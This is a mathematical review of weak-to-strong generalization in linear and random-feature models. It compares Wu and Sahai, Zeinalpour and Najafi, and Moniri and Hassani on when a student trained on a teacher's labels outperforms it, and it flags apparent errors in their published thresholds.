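Since $p_w$ is larger than $Q_w$, this threshold is lower than the published one. In the example it is 0.8 instead of 1.1, so the student succeeds for every u between 1 and 1.3. At u = 1.2, the ratio grows as $n^{0.2}$, so accuracy at n = 10,000 is about 95% instead of 82%.

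The half of the theorem that predicts success therefore still holds, though it is pessimistic, and so does the main result, but the half that predicts failure is wrong. Suppose that teacher and student both have exponents (2, 0.8, 0.6). Then τ is 0.2, and the teacher's error tends to zero, so nearly all its labels are correct. The published threshold is 1.2, so for u = 1.1 the theorem predicts that the student does no better than chance, although the same model succeeds on a smaller number of true labels. A vanishing fraction of wrong labels can't cause that failure, because the survival barely changes and the tail's contamination is at most of order $\sqrt{m/d}$ whatever the labels are.

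The correction matters most for Wu and Sahai's conclusion about self-training, that a model can't go from chance to success by training on its own labels. With the published threshold, the student succeeds only if $p + 1 - Q - Q_w$ is positive, and the teacher fails only if $\tau_w$ is negative. These two quantities are equal when teacher and student have the same exponents, so the requirements contradict each other.

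With the corrected value of $w_1$ and parameters (2, 0.95, 0.6) for both models, the teacher's ratio is of order $n^{-0.05}$, which tends to zero. A student with the same features, trained on $n^{1.4}$ labels from this teacher, has a ratio of order $n^{0.1}$, which grows.

The effect also occurs with fixed numbers. Suppose the true direction has variance 50 and a million tail directions have variance 1. A model trained on 100 true soft labels has a ratio of 0.5 and an accuracy of 65%. It then labels 10,000 new inputs with its real-valued outputs, and a fresh copy of the model trains on these labels. The copy retains a third of the signal in the labels but only about a tenth of the rest, so its ratio is about 1.6 and its accuracy about 82%. The copy is no stronger a model than the original, but it was trained on more inputs, and these contain information about which directions have high variance.

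So the published argument doesn't establish that self-improvement is impossible in this model. Teacher A's student in the earlier example also improved, from 75% to 96%, with the same features as its teacher.

### The simulations

Wu and Sahai checked the theorem with simulated Gaussian data. They trained 8 teachers on n = 50 true labels each, and 16 students for each teacher, and measured accuracy on 100 new inputs. The number of weak labels ranged from 50 to about 160, corresponding to five values of u between 1 and 1.3. For comparison, they also trained the student on m true labels. (They ran a simpler averaging classifier too, which a later section takes up.)

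| Student (p, q, r) | Teacher (p, q, r) | Prediction in the caption | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.6, 0.6) | (1.4, 0.9, 0.5) | success | u > 1.0 |
| (2, 0.9, 0.5) | (1.4, 0.9, 0.5) | success | u > 1.2 |
| (1.5, 0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 0.9, 0.5) | failure | u > 1.7 |
| (2, 0.9, 0.4) | (1.4, 0.9, 0.4) | failure | u > 0.9 |

Wu and Sahai report that the theory correctly predicts the outcome in every setting, but with the captions and parameters as printed, only the first and third rows agree with the theorem over most of the range. In the second row, the theorem predicts success only for the two largest values of u. In the last row, it predicts success over the whole range, although the caption labels that row a failure. The captions or the parameters may contain an error.

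The accuracies rose gradually with m because the ratio in the first row grows little over the range the theorem covers. Ignoring constants, it is about $n^0 = 1$ at u = 1 and $n^{0.1}$ at u = 1.2, the largest value covered, which is about 1.5 for n = 50. Keeping the constants lowers the expected accuracies further. A rough calculation with the survival and contamination formulas gives about 60% for the teacher and a rise from about 63% to 66% for the student over the simulated range, so at this size a predicted success would appear as a small improvement on the teacher.

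These simulations can't settle the question about $w_1$ either. In the first three rows, $p_w$ equals $Q_w$, so the teacher's favoured directions have the same variance as its tail, and the published and corrected thresholds coincide. (Strictly, the model's definition excludes this case.) In the last row, both thresholds are below 1.

### Several labels for each example

Wu and Sahai extend the result to multilabel classification, in which an example can belong to several of k classes at once, as when a photograph shows both a dog and a car. Each class has its own favoured direction, and the label for that class is the sign of the input's coordinate along that direction. k can grow with n, as long as it stays far smaller than the number of favoured directions. Training amounts to solving k separate yes-or-no problems on the same inputs, and the student succeeds under the same conditions as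 before.

They also argue, less formally, that a student trained this way can choose the single best class by taking the highest score. This implies, surprisingly, that weak multilabels can succeed where the same number of true single-class labels would fail. Suppose the running example has $n^{0.55}$ classes and $n^{1.12}$ labels. With true single-class labels, the ratio of survival to contamination has an exponent of (0.52 − 0.55)/2, which is negative, so the student fails. With weak multilabels, u = 1.12 is above the threshold of 1.1, so the student succeeds.

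The reason is that a single-class label is positive for only one of the k classes, so each of the k problems has very few positive examples. A multilabel gives a yes or no for every class. It is noisier but contains far more information, so the comparison is between unequal amounts of supervision. Wu and Sahai connect multilabels to the common practice of training students on a teacher's scores for all classes instead of its top choice.

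### When the truth involves several directions

The jump from 50% to 100% depends on the assumption that the true label follows a single favoured direction. If the label combines several directions, the outcome depends on whether they have equal variance.

The analysis is the same if the true labels depend on several favoured directions instead of one. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 and 0.8 along two favoured directions. Because the favoured variances are equal, rotating the coordinates turns this combination into a single direction with the same variance. Muthukumar and colleagues note that assuming a single direction therefore loses no generality for the minimum-norm interpolator in the two-level model.

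For the weights 0.6 and 0.8, the student learns 0.6μ and 0.8μ, an exact multiple of the truth, so these two directions add no contamination. Wu and Sahai seem to contradict this in their paper's appendix, where they argue heuristically that even a label spread within the favoured directions prevents perfect accuracy. For the same weights, their formula gives contamination of 0.68 times the survival and an accuracy of about 81%. The results differ because the formula adds up each direction's contribution separately and omits the cross terms between them.

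A truth that spans different variances does limit the student, as in the earlier example with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, where accuracy stayed near 80%. In general, let the true weights be α along a favoured direction and β along a tail direction, with $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. While m is far below d, the student's output is close to a multiple of the favoured coordinate, which has a ratio of survival to contamination of α/β. Even if all other contamination vanishes, the error can't fall below

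$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

If the tail contributes 1% of the variance of the true output, the best possible accuracy is about 97%. Reaching 99% requires the tail to contribute less than about 0.1%. As the number of weak labels grows, a student with this limit moves from chance to an intermediate accuracy and stays there. Burns and colleagues' students usually recovered only part of the performance gap, which is compatible with this.

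If the truth lies entirely in the tail, there is no transition, because even a student trained on true labels stays near chance while m is far below d, as in an earlier example.

### Gaussian and nested features

The exact accuracy formula requires Gaussian features. The simulations also used Gaussian features, so they don't test whether the results hold for other distributions. Wu and Sahai expect the theorem to extend to features whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction. That seems plausible, since the thresholds depend only on the orders of magnitude of sums over many inputs and directions.

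*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a similar transition for a nonlinear student network, trained until it fits a linear teacher's labels. Some inputs contain an easy signal, some a hard signal ν, and a fraction $p_b$ contain both. When weak labels are scarce relative to the noise, the student learns the hard signal or fails to, depending on the size of

$$\frac{m\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

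where σ is the noise level. Above one constant the student overfits benignly, and below another its overfitting is harmful. In Wu and Sahai's model, the squared ratio of survival to tail contamination is $m\,w_1^2\lambda_F^2/d$, which has the same form. The strength of the signal relative to the noise takes the place of the favoured variance, and the fraction of inputs with both signals takes the place of $w_1$. The transition therefore doesn't seem to be peculiar to linear students on Gaussian features.

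Because the features are nested, the student can represent its teacher's errors. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example without nesting. One of the student's features equals the true output y. The teacher's version of that feature is $\sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta$, where ζ is noise absent from the student's features. Each model also has many low-variance noise features of its own.

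The teacher minimizes its squared error by multiplying its feature by $\sqrt\eta$. Its labels are then $\eta y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$, with a squared error of $1-\eta$. The student fits these labels almost exactly, using its noise features to fit ζ, but on new inputs it predicts about $\eta y$, so its squared error is about $(1-\eta)^2$. With η = 0.6, the teacher's error is 0.4 and the student's is about 0.16.

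By this measure, the student improves only partially on the teacher, and its error does not drop to zero. But ηy always has the same sign as y, so the student's classification error tends to zero. If y is Gaussian, the teacher gets about 78% of the signs right. Nesting makes improvement harder here, because without it the teacher's noise acts as random noise for the student.

The student can do worse when the two sets of features are related differently. If the teacher's tail errors lie along directions to which the student gives intermediate variance, Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its teacher once it has enough weak labels.

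## How the number of weak labels controls what the student keeps

With more weak labels, a student keeps more of what its teacher learned, including its errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi isolate this effect by giving the teacher and student the same d features and the same minimum-norm rule. The teacher fits n true labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the student fits m soft labels from the teacher. Depending on m, the student can still have a lower squared error than the teacher.

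### The student as a projection of the teacher

As shown earlier, the student's weight vector $w_S$ is the projection of the teacher's, $w_T$, onto the span of the student's m inputs:

$$w_S = P\,w_T, \qquad P = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}X .$$

The teacher never saw these m inputs, so P is independent of everything that shaped $w_T$, including the noise in the true labels. The student's inputs therefore aren't tailored to the teacher's particular mistakes, and any filtering must come from the variances.

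When the number of weak labels m is at least d, the student filters out nothing from the teacher's weights. Any two weight vectors that fit the labels differ by a vector at right angles to every input. With m ≥ d, Gaussian inputs with some variance in every direction span the whole space with probability 1, so only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. Since the teacher's weights fit the labels, the student's weights must equal them. The student can therefore outperform the teacher only when m < d.

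With $m < d$ weak labels, the student keeps only the part of $w_T$ that lies in a random $m$-dimensional subspace. Zeinalpour and Najafi's retention lemma describes the average of $P$, the projection onto this subspace. In the coordinates of the feature directions, this average is diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the retained shares discussed earlier, which add up to $m$ and are larger for high-variance directions.

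The proof uses the formula $q_i/(1+q_i)$ for the share of direction i, where $q_i = \lambda_i z_i^\top R_i^{-1} z_i$ and $R_i$ is the Gram matrix of all the other directions:

- Flipping the sign of the inputs' coordinates along one direction leaves their distribution unchanged but flips the off-diagonal entries of P in that row. These entries therefore average to zero.
- With m < d, the matrix $R_i$ has an inverse, so $q_i$ is positive and finite and the share lies between 0 and 1.
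- Raising $\lambda_i$ raises the share of direction i, and raising any other variance lowers it. Comparing two directions with their variances swapped gives the ordering.
- The diagonal entries of a projection onto m dimensions always add up to m.

A student can favour the high-variance direction, where the truth lies, and still do worse than its teacher. In the first section's example with variances 9 and 1, a student with one weak label has average shares of 0.75 and 0.25 over all Gaussian inputs, but its average squared error is 2.5, compared with the teacher's 1. One label is too few to keep enough of the truth. Each single projection also mixes the two directions, which turns some of the truth into error, and the average shares don't capture this mixing.

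### Equal variances

When all variances equal λ, the formula given earlier for the student's error takes only a few lines to derive. Let $w^*$ be the true weight vector. The student's error in the weights is

$$P w_T - w^* = P(w_T - w^*) - (I-P)\,w^* .$$

The first part lies in the span of the inputs and the second is orthogonal to it, so their squared lengths add. By symmetry, this random subspace contains on average a fraction m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. Multiplying by λ gives the earlier formula, and subtracting the result from the teacher's error gives a gain of $(1-m/d)(E_{\text{teacher}} - E_0)$, where $E_0$ is the error of always predicting zero. The gain is positive exactly when the teacher does worse than predicting zero.

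With every variance set to 1, Zeinalpour and Najafi's general formula for the gain is positive whenever $\sigma^2 > d - n$, so their claim that equal variances rule out a gain without an explicit ridge penalty does not hold in this case.

A teacher need not be extreme to be worse than predicting zero. In this model the true weights are random, with mean 0 and variance 1 along every direction, so the true output has variance d. With d = 400 and n = 200, the teacher is worse than predicting zero once the noise has about half the variance of the true output. With n = 390, noise with about 2% of that variance is enough, because fitting the labels with barely enough features takes very large weights. The claim does hold for useful teachers, and it also holds for accuracy.

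### What the student removes and what it loses

For unequal variances, Zeinalpour and Najafi derive a formula that becomes exact as d, n and m grow in proportion. Write $t_i$ for the teacher's shares, which add up to n, and $s_i$ for the student's, which add up to m. Let $\gamma_T$ be the sum of the teacher's squared shares divided by n, and $\gamma_S$ the sum of the student's squared shares divided by m. Fitting noise gives the teacher an error of

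$$e_i = \frac{\sigma^2\, t_i^2}{n(1-\gamma_T)}$$

along direction i. In this notation the gain is

$$\sum_i e_i\left[2(1-s_i) - \frac{(1-s_i)^2}{1-\gamma_S}\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma_S}\sum_i \lambda_i t_i (1-s_i)^2 .$$

The first sum is the teacher's error from noise minus the error that this noise causes in the student. If $\gamma_S$ were zero, the bracket would be $1 - s_i^2$, the fraction of the squared error that scaling by $s_i$ removes. Dividing by $1-\gamma_S$ accounts for the new error created by mixing directions. The second sum is the signal that the teacher learned and the student loses.

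The second sum always adds to the student's error, so in this model a student can't outperform a teacher trained on noiseless labels. Without noise, the teacher's weight vector is a projection of the true weights. Averaged over the random true weights, what the teacher learned along each direction is uncorrelated with what it missed, so discarding any of what it learned only adds error. This result assumes that the true weights have the same typical size in every direction. If they lie only in high-variance directions, as in the earlier examples, a noiseless teacher can make errors in the tail that a student would filter out.

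### Variances that follow a power law

Suppose the variance of direction i is $i^{-\alpha}$, with α above 1, and n stays a fixed fraction of d. Then the true output and the error that the teacher makes by fitting noise lie mostly in different directions. With α = 1.8, d = 400 and n = 200, the first ten directions account for about 90% of the true output's variance but only about 8% of that error. Most of the error is spread over hundreds of low-variance directions.

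The outcome changes at α = 2, and the earlier result on tempered overfitting explains why. Let V be the teacher's total noise error, the sum of the $e_i$. If m is large but still far below d, the student learns almost nothing about the directions that hold this error, so the error acts like random noise of variance V in the weak labels. An interpolator with power-law variances turns label noise of variance V into an error of $(\alpha-1)V$ on new inputs. With many labels the lost signal is negligible, so the gain is

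$$V - (\alpha - 1)V = (2-\alpha)V .$$

The student keeps 80% of the teacher's noise error with α = 1.8 but increases that error by 20% with α = 2.2. The teacher's mistakes act as noise for both students, but only the first has a tail flat enough to absorb it without amplifying it.

Zeinalpour and Najafi examine two ways for m to grow or stay put as d grows, with some noise in the true labels:

| Decay exponent | m a fixed fraction of d | m fixed |
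|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | gain for every fraction below 1 | with little noise, a loss for the smallest m and a gain for large m |
| Above 2 | gain only above a critical fraction | with little noise, a loss for every m |

The entry for fractions of d when $\alpha > 2$ holds up to $\alpha = 1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41. For faster decay, small fractions cause a loss, and whether larger ones help can depend on n/d. The last entry for fixed m holds up to $\alpha = 2.5$. At $\alpha = 2$, every fixed fraction of d still gives a gain, but for large fixed m the sign of the gain depends on whether V is above $\pi^2/4$, or about 2.5.

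A student with an exponent above 2 can still gain when m is a large enough fraction of d, because it then reproduces only some of the teacher's noise error and filters out the rest. Along the directions where it reproduces the error, it does no worse than the teacher. Because the critical number of labels is a fraction of d, a number that is enough for one model may be too few for a larger one. If the fraction is 0.084, as in one of the cases below, 100 labels are enough with 400 features but not with 4,000.

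For exponents below 2, the fixed-m formula balances removed noise against lost signal. Take α = 1.8 with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and n = d/2, which gives V ≈ 0.89. With 10 labels, the student removes 0.25 of noise error but loses 0.41 of signal. With 100 labels, it removes 0.19 and loses only 0.07. For low noise, the crossover comes at about

$$m \approx \left[\frac{c_\alpha}{(2-\alpha)V}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}, \qquad c_\alpha = \left[\frac{\pi/\alpha}{\sin(\pi/\alpha)}\right]^{\alpha}.$$

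The student needs more labels to improve on a more accurate teacher. At α = 1.8, cutting the noise variance to a tenth raises the required number of labels about eighteenfold.

Some of these results are less secure than others. The method behind the formula requires m to grow in proportion to d. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the formula also holds when m is fixed or grows more slowly than d. They say so in the appendix, but in the main text they present the results as a complete account. The simulations are the main evidence for the assumption.

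In other theories of weak-to-strong learning, the gain comes from a difference in how the two models train. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for ridge regression that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation. A small m has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because a student with fewer labels than the teacher has a larger implicit ridge per label. This difference can't fully explain the gain, because with α at most 2 the gain persists when m is larger than n and the student is the less regularised of the two. Even then, the student's shrinkage adds to the shrinkage the teacher has already applied.

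### Simulations with 400 features

Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated this model with d = 400 and n = 200, averaging over 1,000 trials per setting. The table gives the ranges of m with a positive gain, first from the formula for these values of d and n, then from the simulations. The two error columns are rough calculations from the same formulas.

| α | $\sigma^2$ | Teacher's error | Error of predicting zero | Gain by the formula | Gain in the simulations |
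|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | m above 15.3 | m above 17.4 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 | every m below 400 | every m below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | m above 33.6 | m above 38.4 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | m below 3.7 or above 28.4 | m below 2.5 or above 29.1 |

(The crossings are fractional because they come from curves drawn through whole numbers of labels.)

The formula for d = 400 predicts the crossings fairly well, but the limits are less reliable at this size. In the first row, the fixed-m limit puts the crossing at 24.5, and the low-noise approximation above gives about 31, nearly twice the simulated value. In the third row, the critical fraction of 0.084 corresponds to 33.6 labels, which agrees with the finite-size formula.

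In the last row, the student beats its teacher in two separate ranges. It does better with one or two labels, worse with ten, and better again with fifty. Zeinalpour and Najafi attribute the lower range to teacher errors concentrated near high-variance directions. The errors in the table suggest a simpler reason. At this noise level the teacher is far worse than predicting zero, so a student that discards most of the teacher's weight vector is bound to do better. With one label, the fixed-m formula gives the student an error of about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the teacher and 1.5 for predicting zero. The student benefits from shrinkage here, as it does with equal variances. In the upper range, the student instead recovers nearly all of the signal and still has less noise error than its teacher.

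The first row is the better test of the theory because its teacher is useful. With 100 weak labels, the formula gives the student an error of about 0.7 instead of 0.9. This converts roughly to an accuracy of 82% for the student and 80% for the teacher, which is a small improvement.

In these four settings, too many labels never make the student worse than its teacher. As m approaches d, the student becomes a copy of the teacher and its gain shrinks to zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi compare this with measurements of distillation in language models, which a later section covers. In their second model, too many labels can make the student worse than its teacher.

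### A student with more features than its teacher

In the second model, the teacher and student have different features. Of the d input directions, k are signal directions, each with variance 1. The rest are background directions that all have the same small variance, and their total variance stays fixed as d grows. The true output depends only on the signal directions, and there is no label noise.

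Each model's features are random linear combinations of the inputs. The number of features is the model's width, $N_T$ for the teacher and $N_S$ for the student. The teacher is the best predictor of the true output that its features allow, as if trained on unlimited true labels, so all its error comes from its limited width. Its features also contain some of the background, which enters its output. The student fits $m$ of the teacher's labels by the minimum-norm rule, or by least squares if it can't fit them all. It trains to convergence, whereas an earlier analysis of the same random features relies on early stopping, which the next section covers.

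If both m and $N_S$ exceed d, the student can express the teacher and has enough labels to determine it, so it becomes an exact copy. If either is smaller than k, the student can't recover the signal and does worse than its teacher. Between these extremes, the result depends on which of the two is scarcer. Write f = k/d for the signal fraction, and $\rho_m$, $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ for m, $N_S$ and $N_T$ divided by d. The teacher enters the conditions through

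$$\Lambda = \begin{cases} f-\rho_T & \text{if } \rho_T < f,\\[2pt] \dfrac{(1-f)(\rho_T-f)}{1-\rho_T} & \text{if } \rho_T > f .\end{cases}$$

When labels are scarcer than features, so that $\rho_m$ lies between f and the smaller of 1 and $\rho_S$, the student gains if and only if

$$2\rho_m^2 - (\rho_S + 3f - \Lambda)\,\rho_m + 2f\rho_S < 0 .$$

A quadratic of this shape is negative only between its two roots, so m has to lie in a window. When features are scarcer, with $\rho_S$ between f and the smaller of 1 and $\rho_m$, the student gains if and only if

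$$\rho_S - f > \Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_m > \frac{2\rho_S(\rho_S-f)}{\rho_S-f-\Lambda} .$$

The number of labels then only has to exceed a threshold.

Zeinalpour and Najafi's main example has a signal fraction of 0.05, a teacher of width 0.04d and a student of width 0.8d. With d = 400, that is 20 signal directions, 16 teacher features and 320 student features. Λ is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. The first condition becomes $2\rho_m^2 - 0.94\rho_m + 0.08 < 0$, which holds when $\rho_m$ is between about 0.112 and 0.358. The threshold in the second condition is 1.6 × 0.75/0.74, or about 1.62.

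| Weak labels as a fraction of d | Number of labels with d = 400 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.11 | below 45 | loss |
| 0.11 to 0.36 | 45 to 143 | gain |
| 0.36 to 1.62 | 143 to 649 | loss |
| above 1.62 | above 649 | gain |

The loss in the middle occurs because the student has as many labels as features at m = 320. Its 320 features can't express the teacher exactly, so part of each label acts as noise. The student has barely enough features to fit this noise, so fitting it takes very large weights, as it did earlier for an interpolator with 110 tail directions and 100 labels. With fewer labels, the student has spare features to fit the noise, while with more labels it can no longer fit every label, and the noise averages out as labels are added.

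Width has a similar effect when m is fixed. With 200 labels in the same example, the student does better than its teacher at widths between about 25 and 95, worse at widths from there up to about 430 (including a student with 320 features), and better again at larger widths.

Zeinalpour and Najafi call this the active-bottleneck principle. Whichever of m and $N_S$ is scarcer must have an intermediate value, while the other only needs to exceed a threshold. They also find that a gain always requires the student to be wider than the teacher, which in this example means more than 0.06d, or 24, features. In the first model the student did not need to be wider, because it had the same features as the teacher.

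Simulations with 200 trials follow the predicted curves closely, except near m = $N_S$, where the error varies greatly between trials. In a second setting, with a signal fraction of 0.2, a teacher of width 0.16d and a student of width 0.8d, the theory predicts no lower window and a gain only for m/d above 1.71. In simulations the gain began at 1.90, close to the finite-size formula's 1.83. Two more sets of simulations tested cases where the theory predicts that the student fails. One fixed the student's width at 10 features, half the number of signal directions, and varied m, and the other fixed m at 10 and varied the width. The student did worse than its teacher throughout, as predicted.

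The conditions determine whether the gain is positive, but not how large it is. A teacher with 16 features for 20 signal directions misses part of the truth, and its labels contain no information about that part, so the student can only remove the background from the teacher's output. At d = 400, a rough calculation by the paper's method gives the teacher a squared error of about 0.37, of which the student could remove at most about 0.10. As d grows with all the fractions fixed, the teacher's error tends to 0.2 and the removable part tends to zero, so a positive gain can be negligible in large models of this kind. This limit matters less when the teacher has more features than there are signal directions, because its whole error also tends to zero.

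### Reconciling the two accounts of self-improvement

In the first model, a student with the same features and learning rule as its teacher does better than the teacher. Wu and Sahai conclude that a model can't go from chance to success by training on its own labels. Their argument has a gap, described in the previous section, but the two results would be compatible even if their conclusion held.

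Accuracy and squared error measure different things. In the earlier example of a model that trained a fresh copy of itself, accuracy rose from 65% to 82%, but squared error also rose, from about 0.990 to 0.997, because the copy's outputs were even smaller. By Zeinalpour and Najafi's measure, this student is slightly worse than its teacher. When the teacher is very noisy and the variances are equal, the student has a lower squared error than its teacher but is no better at getting the sign right.

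The improvements also differ in size. In the power-law model with α below 2, the student's error settles at a fixed fraction of the teacher's as d grows. A student that goes from 80% to 82% accuracy has improved itself, but by much less than the jump from chance to success that Wu and Sahai rule out.

The variances explain much of this difference in size. Under a power law, a few leading directions hold most of the true output's variance, and a teacher with n proportional to d learns them almost completely. The teacher loses accuracy because it has also fitted noise, and the student removes some of that noise. In the two-level model, a teacher near chance has learned only a vanishing share of the signal, so its student has to strengthen a faint signal relative to the contamination.

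## Explicit regularisation and early stopping compared with interpolation

A student that fits every weak label can improve on its teacher without a regularisation penalty. However, practitioners often add a penalty or stop training early. Both methods leave part of each weak label unfitted, and several theories of weak-to-strong learning depend on one or the other.

### How much of the labels each rule fits

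Write μ for an eigenvalue of the Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ and κ₀ for an explicit ridge penalty, which the earlier formulas called μ. Split the weak labels into components along the eigenvectors of $K$. Each training rule then fits a fraction of each component that depends only on its eigenvalue:

| Rule | Fraction of the component fitted |
|---|---|
| Interpolation | 1 |
| Ridge with penalty κ₀ | $\mu/(\mu+\kappa_0)$ |
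| Gradient descent, stopped at step t | $1-(1-\eta\mu)^t$ |

The second line holds because the ridge student's outputs on its training inputs are $K(K+\kappa_0 I)^{-1}y$. The third line holds because, as shown earlier, each step of gradient descent from zero multiplies the residual by $1-\eta\mu$.

Under all three rules the weights are $X^\top a$. The coefficient of $a$ along each eigenvector is the label's component along that eigenvector times the fitted fraction, divided by μ. The variances affect the weights through $X^\top$ in the same way under each rule, so all three favour high-variance directions.

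Where μ is small, ridge fits a fraction of about $\mu/\kappa_0$ and gradient descent fits about $\eta t\mu$, so stopping at step t resembles a penalty of $1/(\eta t)$. Where μ is large, the fraction that gradient descent leaves unfitted shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, whereas ridge leaves about $\kappa_0/\mu$ unfitted.

Ridge and early stopping often perform about equally well. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) found their performance similar enough to use the ridge formula to predict the best stopping time. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) studies a linear model that learns T tasks in turn, where early stopping with a suitable step size matches the best ridge penalty up to a correction of order 1/T. Neither paper concerns weak labels, but a teacher's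 errors in the tail act much like the noise in these models.

### A penalty in the running example

In the running example, the student has 100 soft labels from teacher A, whose errors lie in the tail. The signal direction has variance 1, and the implicit ridge κ is 10. The Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of about 110, for the signal, and 99 of about 10, for everything else.

A penalty of κ₀ = 90 raises the total ridge from 10 to 100. The signal's survival in the student then falls from 0.91 to 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. The student fits only a tenth of the teacher's errors, so the coefficients that fit them shrink to a tenth of their former size, and the contamination falls ninefold, from 0.10 to about 0.011.

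Gradient descent with a step size of 0.005 gives two more students for comparison:

| Student of teacher A | Signal component fitted | Rest fitted | Survival | Contamination | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.03 |
| Ridge, κ₀ = 90 | 55% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.011 | 99% | 0.25 |
| Gradient descent, 1 step | 55% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.007 | over 99% | 0.25 |
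| Gradient descent, 5 steps | 98% | 23% | 0.89 | 0.024 | 99% | 0.02 |

(The squared errors include the chance overlap of A's errors with the true direction, which is why interpolation has 0.03 here instead of the 0.02 given earlier.)

The ridge penalty raises accuracy by about three points and makes the squared error roughly nine times as large. Nearly all of the added squared error comes from shrinkage. If the ridge student's outputs were doubled, its squared error would be about 0.01, lower than that of interpolation.

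Five steps of gradient descent improve on interpolation by both measures. The eigenvalues 110 and 10 are far enough apart that the student finishes learning the signal before it has fitted a quarter of the errors. By 50 steps it has fitted 92% of them, and the advantage over interpolation is nearly gone.

The implicit ridge improves accuracy less than an explicit one because the interpolator still memorises, in the tail, whatever part of the labels the high-variance direction leaves unfitted. This memorised part contaminates predictions on new inputs. An explicit penalty leaves that part of the labels unfitted, so it contaminates predictions less.

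Adding 90,000 more tail directions of variance 0.001 would also raise the implicit ridge to 100. The interpolator's survival would again be 0.5, but its contamination would be 0.035, about three times that of the ridge student, and its accuracy would be about 98%. If the same added variance were spread over more and more directions, the contamination would approach the ridge student's. An explicit penalty therefore acts like an extra tail whose variance is spread over infinitely many directions, which can fit any training labels without affecting predictions on new inputs.

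A penalty helps less when the contamination comes from high-variance directions. Suppose the student has a second direction of variance 1 that is irrelevant to the truth. Chance overlaps with that direction now make up much of the contamination, and the penalty shrinks them along with the signal. Setting κ₀ = 90 then raises accuracy only from about 95% to about 96%.

For teacher B, whose error lies entirely in such a direction, the penalty lowers both survival and contamination to 0.5, and the student's accuracy stays at 75%. The student's squared error falls from 0.83 to 0.5, but only because its outputs are smaller.

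### Zero and negative penalties

The penalty that is best for accuracy can be far too large for squared error. In the running example, accuracy keeps rising with κ₀, but squared error is lowest at a penalty of about 1, where it is only about 1% lower than with interpolation. The implicit ridge of 10 already provides nearly all the shrinkage needed to minimise squared error.

With cleaner labels, the implicit ridge is too strong and the best penalty is negative. If the 100 labels are exact true outputs, the interpolator's squared error is 0.0083, nearly all from shrinkage. A penalty of −5 lowers the total ridge from 10 to 5 and reduces the squared error to about 0.0024.

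With a negative penalty, the training objective has no minimum, because the student can lower it without limit by adding weight orthogonal to its training inputs. The student therefore has to be defined by the formula $X^\top(K+\kappa_0 I)^{-1}y$, which gives sensible results only while −κ₀ is below the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, about 8.1 here. The resulting student overshoots its labels. With exact labels and a penalty of −5, its outputs on the training inputs are about 5% too large.

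The overshoot is harmful if the labels are noisy, because the student also exaggerates the noise. With teacher A's labels, a penalty of −5 raises the squared error from about 0.03 to about 0.05. In this example, the best penalty is negative if the variance of the label errors is less than about 0.7 times the variance of the true output, and positive otherwise.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez identified this effect in 2020 and attributed it, as here, to the implicit ridge of the low-variance directions. Tsigler and Bartlett's bounds also cover negative penalties. In weak-to-strong learning, any positive penalty may therefore increase the squared error of a student with a heavy tail and a fairly accurate teacher, even though the same penalty makes the student right more often.

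### Correcting an under-regularised teacher

Moniri and Hassani give both the teacher and the student ridge penalties and ask when the student has the lower squared error. All d features are independent with variance 1, and the true weights are random, scaled so that the true output has variance 1. The teacher trains on n labels with noise of variance σ². The teacher's best penalty is then σ²d.

If the teacher's penalty is at least that large, no student penalty gives a gain. If it is smaller, the student's own penalty can compensate. With more weak labels than features, any small enough positive student penalty gives a gain. With fewer weak labels than features, the student's penalty has to lie between two positive limits, and for some teachers no penalty works.

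Suppose the teacher has 500 features and is trained without a penalty on 2,000 true labels with noise of variance 1. Its squared error is about 0.33, compared with 0.24 under the best penalty. A ridge student with unlimited weak labels learns the teacher's weight vector multiplied by a constant below 1. The best constant is 0.75, which reduces the student's error to 0.25.

Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any output, so the teacher and student are both about 83% accurate. With limited labels, the student still can't be more accurate than its teacher, because all the variances are equal. In this model, the student improves on the teacher only by correcting the scale of its outputs, which doesn't help a user who needs only yes-or-no answers.

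When the student has fewer labels than features, the condition that Moniri and Hassani print doesn't follow from their own formula for the errors. As printed, it would make nearly optimal teachers the easiest to beat. For a teacher that has more labels than features and no penalty, their error formula implies that a gain is possible only if the teacher's squared error exceeds

$$\frac{1}{4\gamma - 4\sqrt{\gamma^2-\gamma} - 1}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{d}{m}.$$

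A student trained with a penalty can improve on its teacher only if the teacher's error is above a threshold. With d = 500 features and m = 416 weak labels, as in one simulation, the threshold is 0.54. It is 1/3 when m equals d, and it approaches 1 as labels become scarce. Without a penalty, the teacher's error must be above 1, the error of always predicting zero. A penalty therefore widens the range of teachers on which the student can improve, but only slightly when labels are few.

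### Whether lost information helps or hurts

Moniri and Hassani say a larger penalty is needed because a student with more features than labels loses some information. Zeinalpour and Najafi agree that information is lost but say the loss isn't harmful in itself, since the lost part may contain more of the teacher's error than of the truth.

Each conclusion is correct for its own model. When the variances are equal, as Moniri and Hassani assume, the student loses the same proportion of the true signal as of the teacher's error. Under Zeinalpour and Najafi's power law, a student with enough labels loses mainly error.

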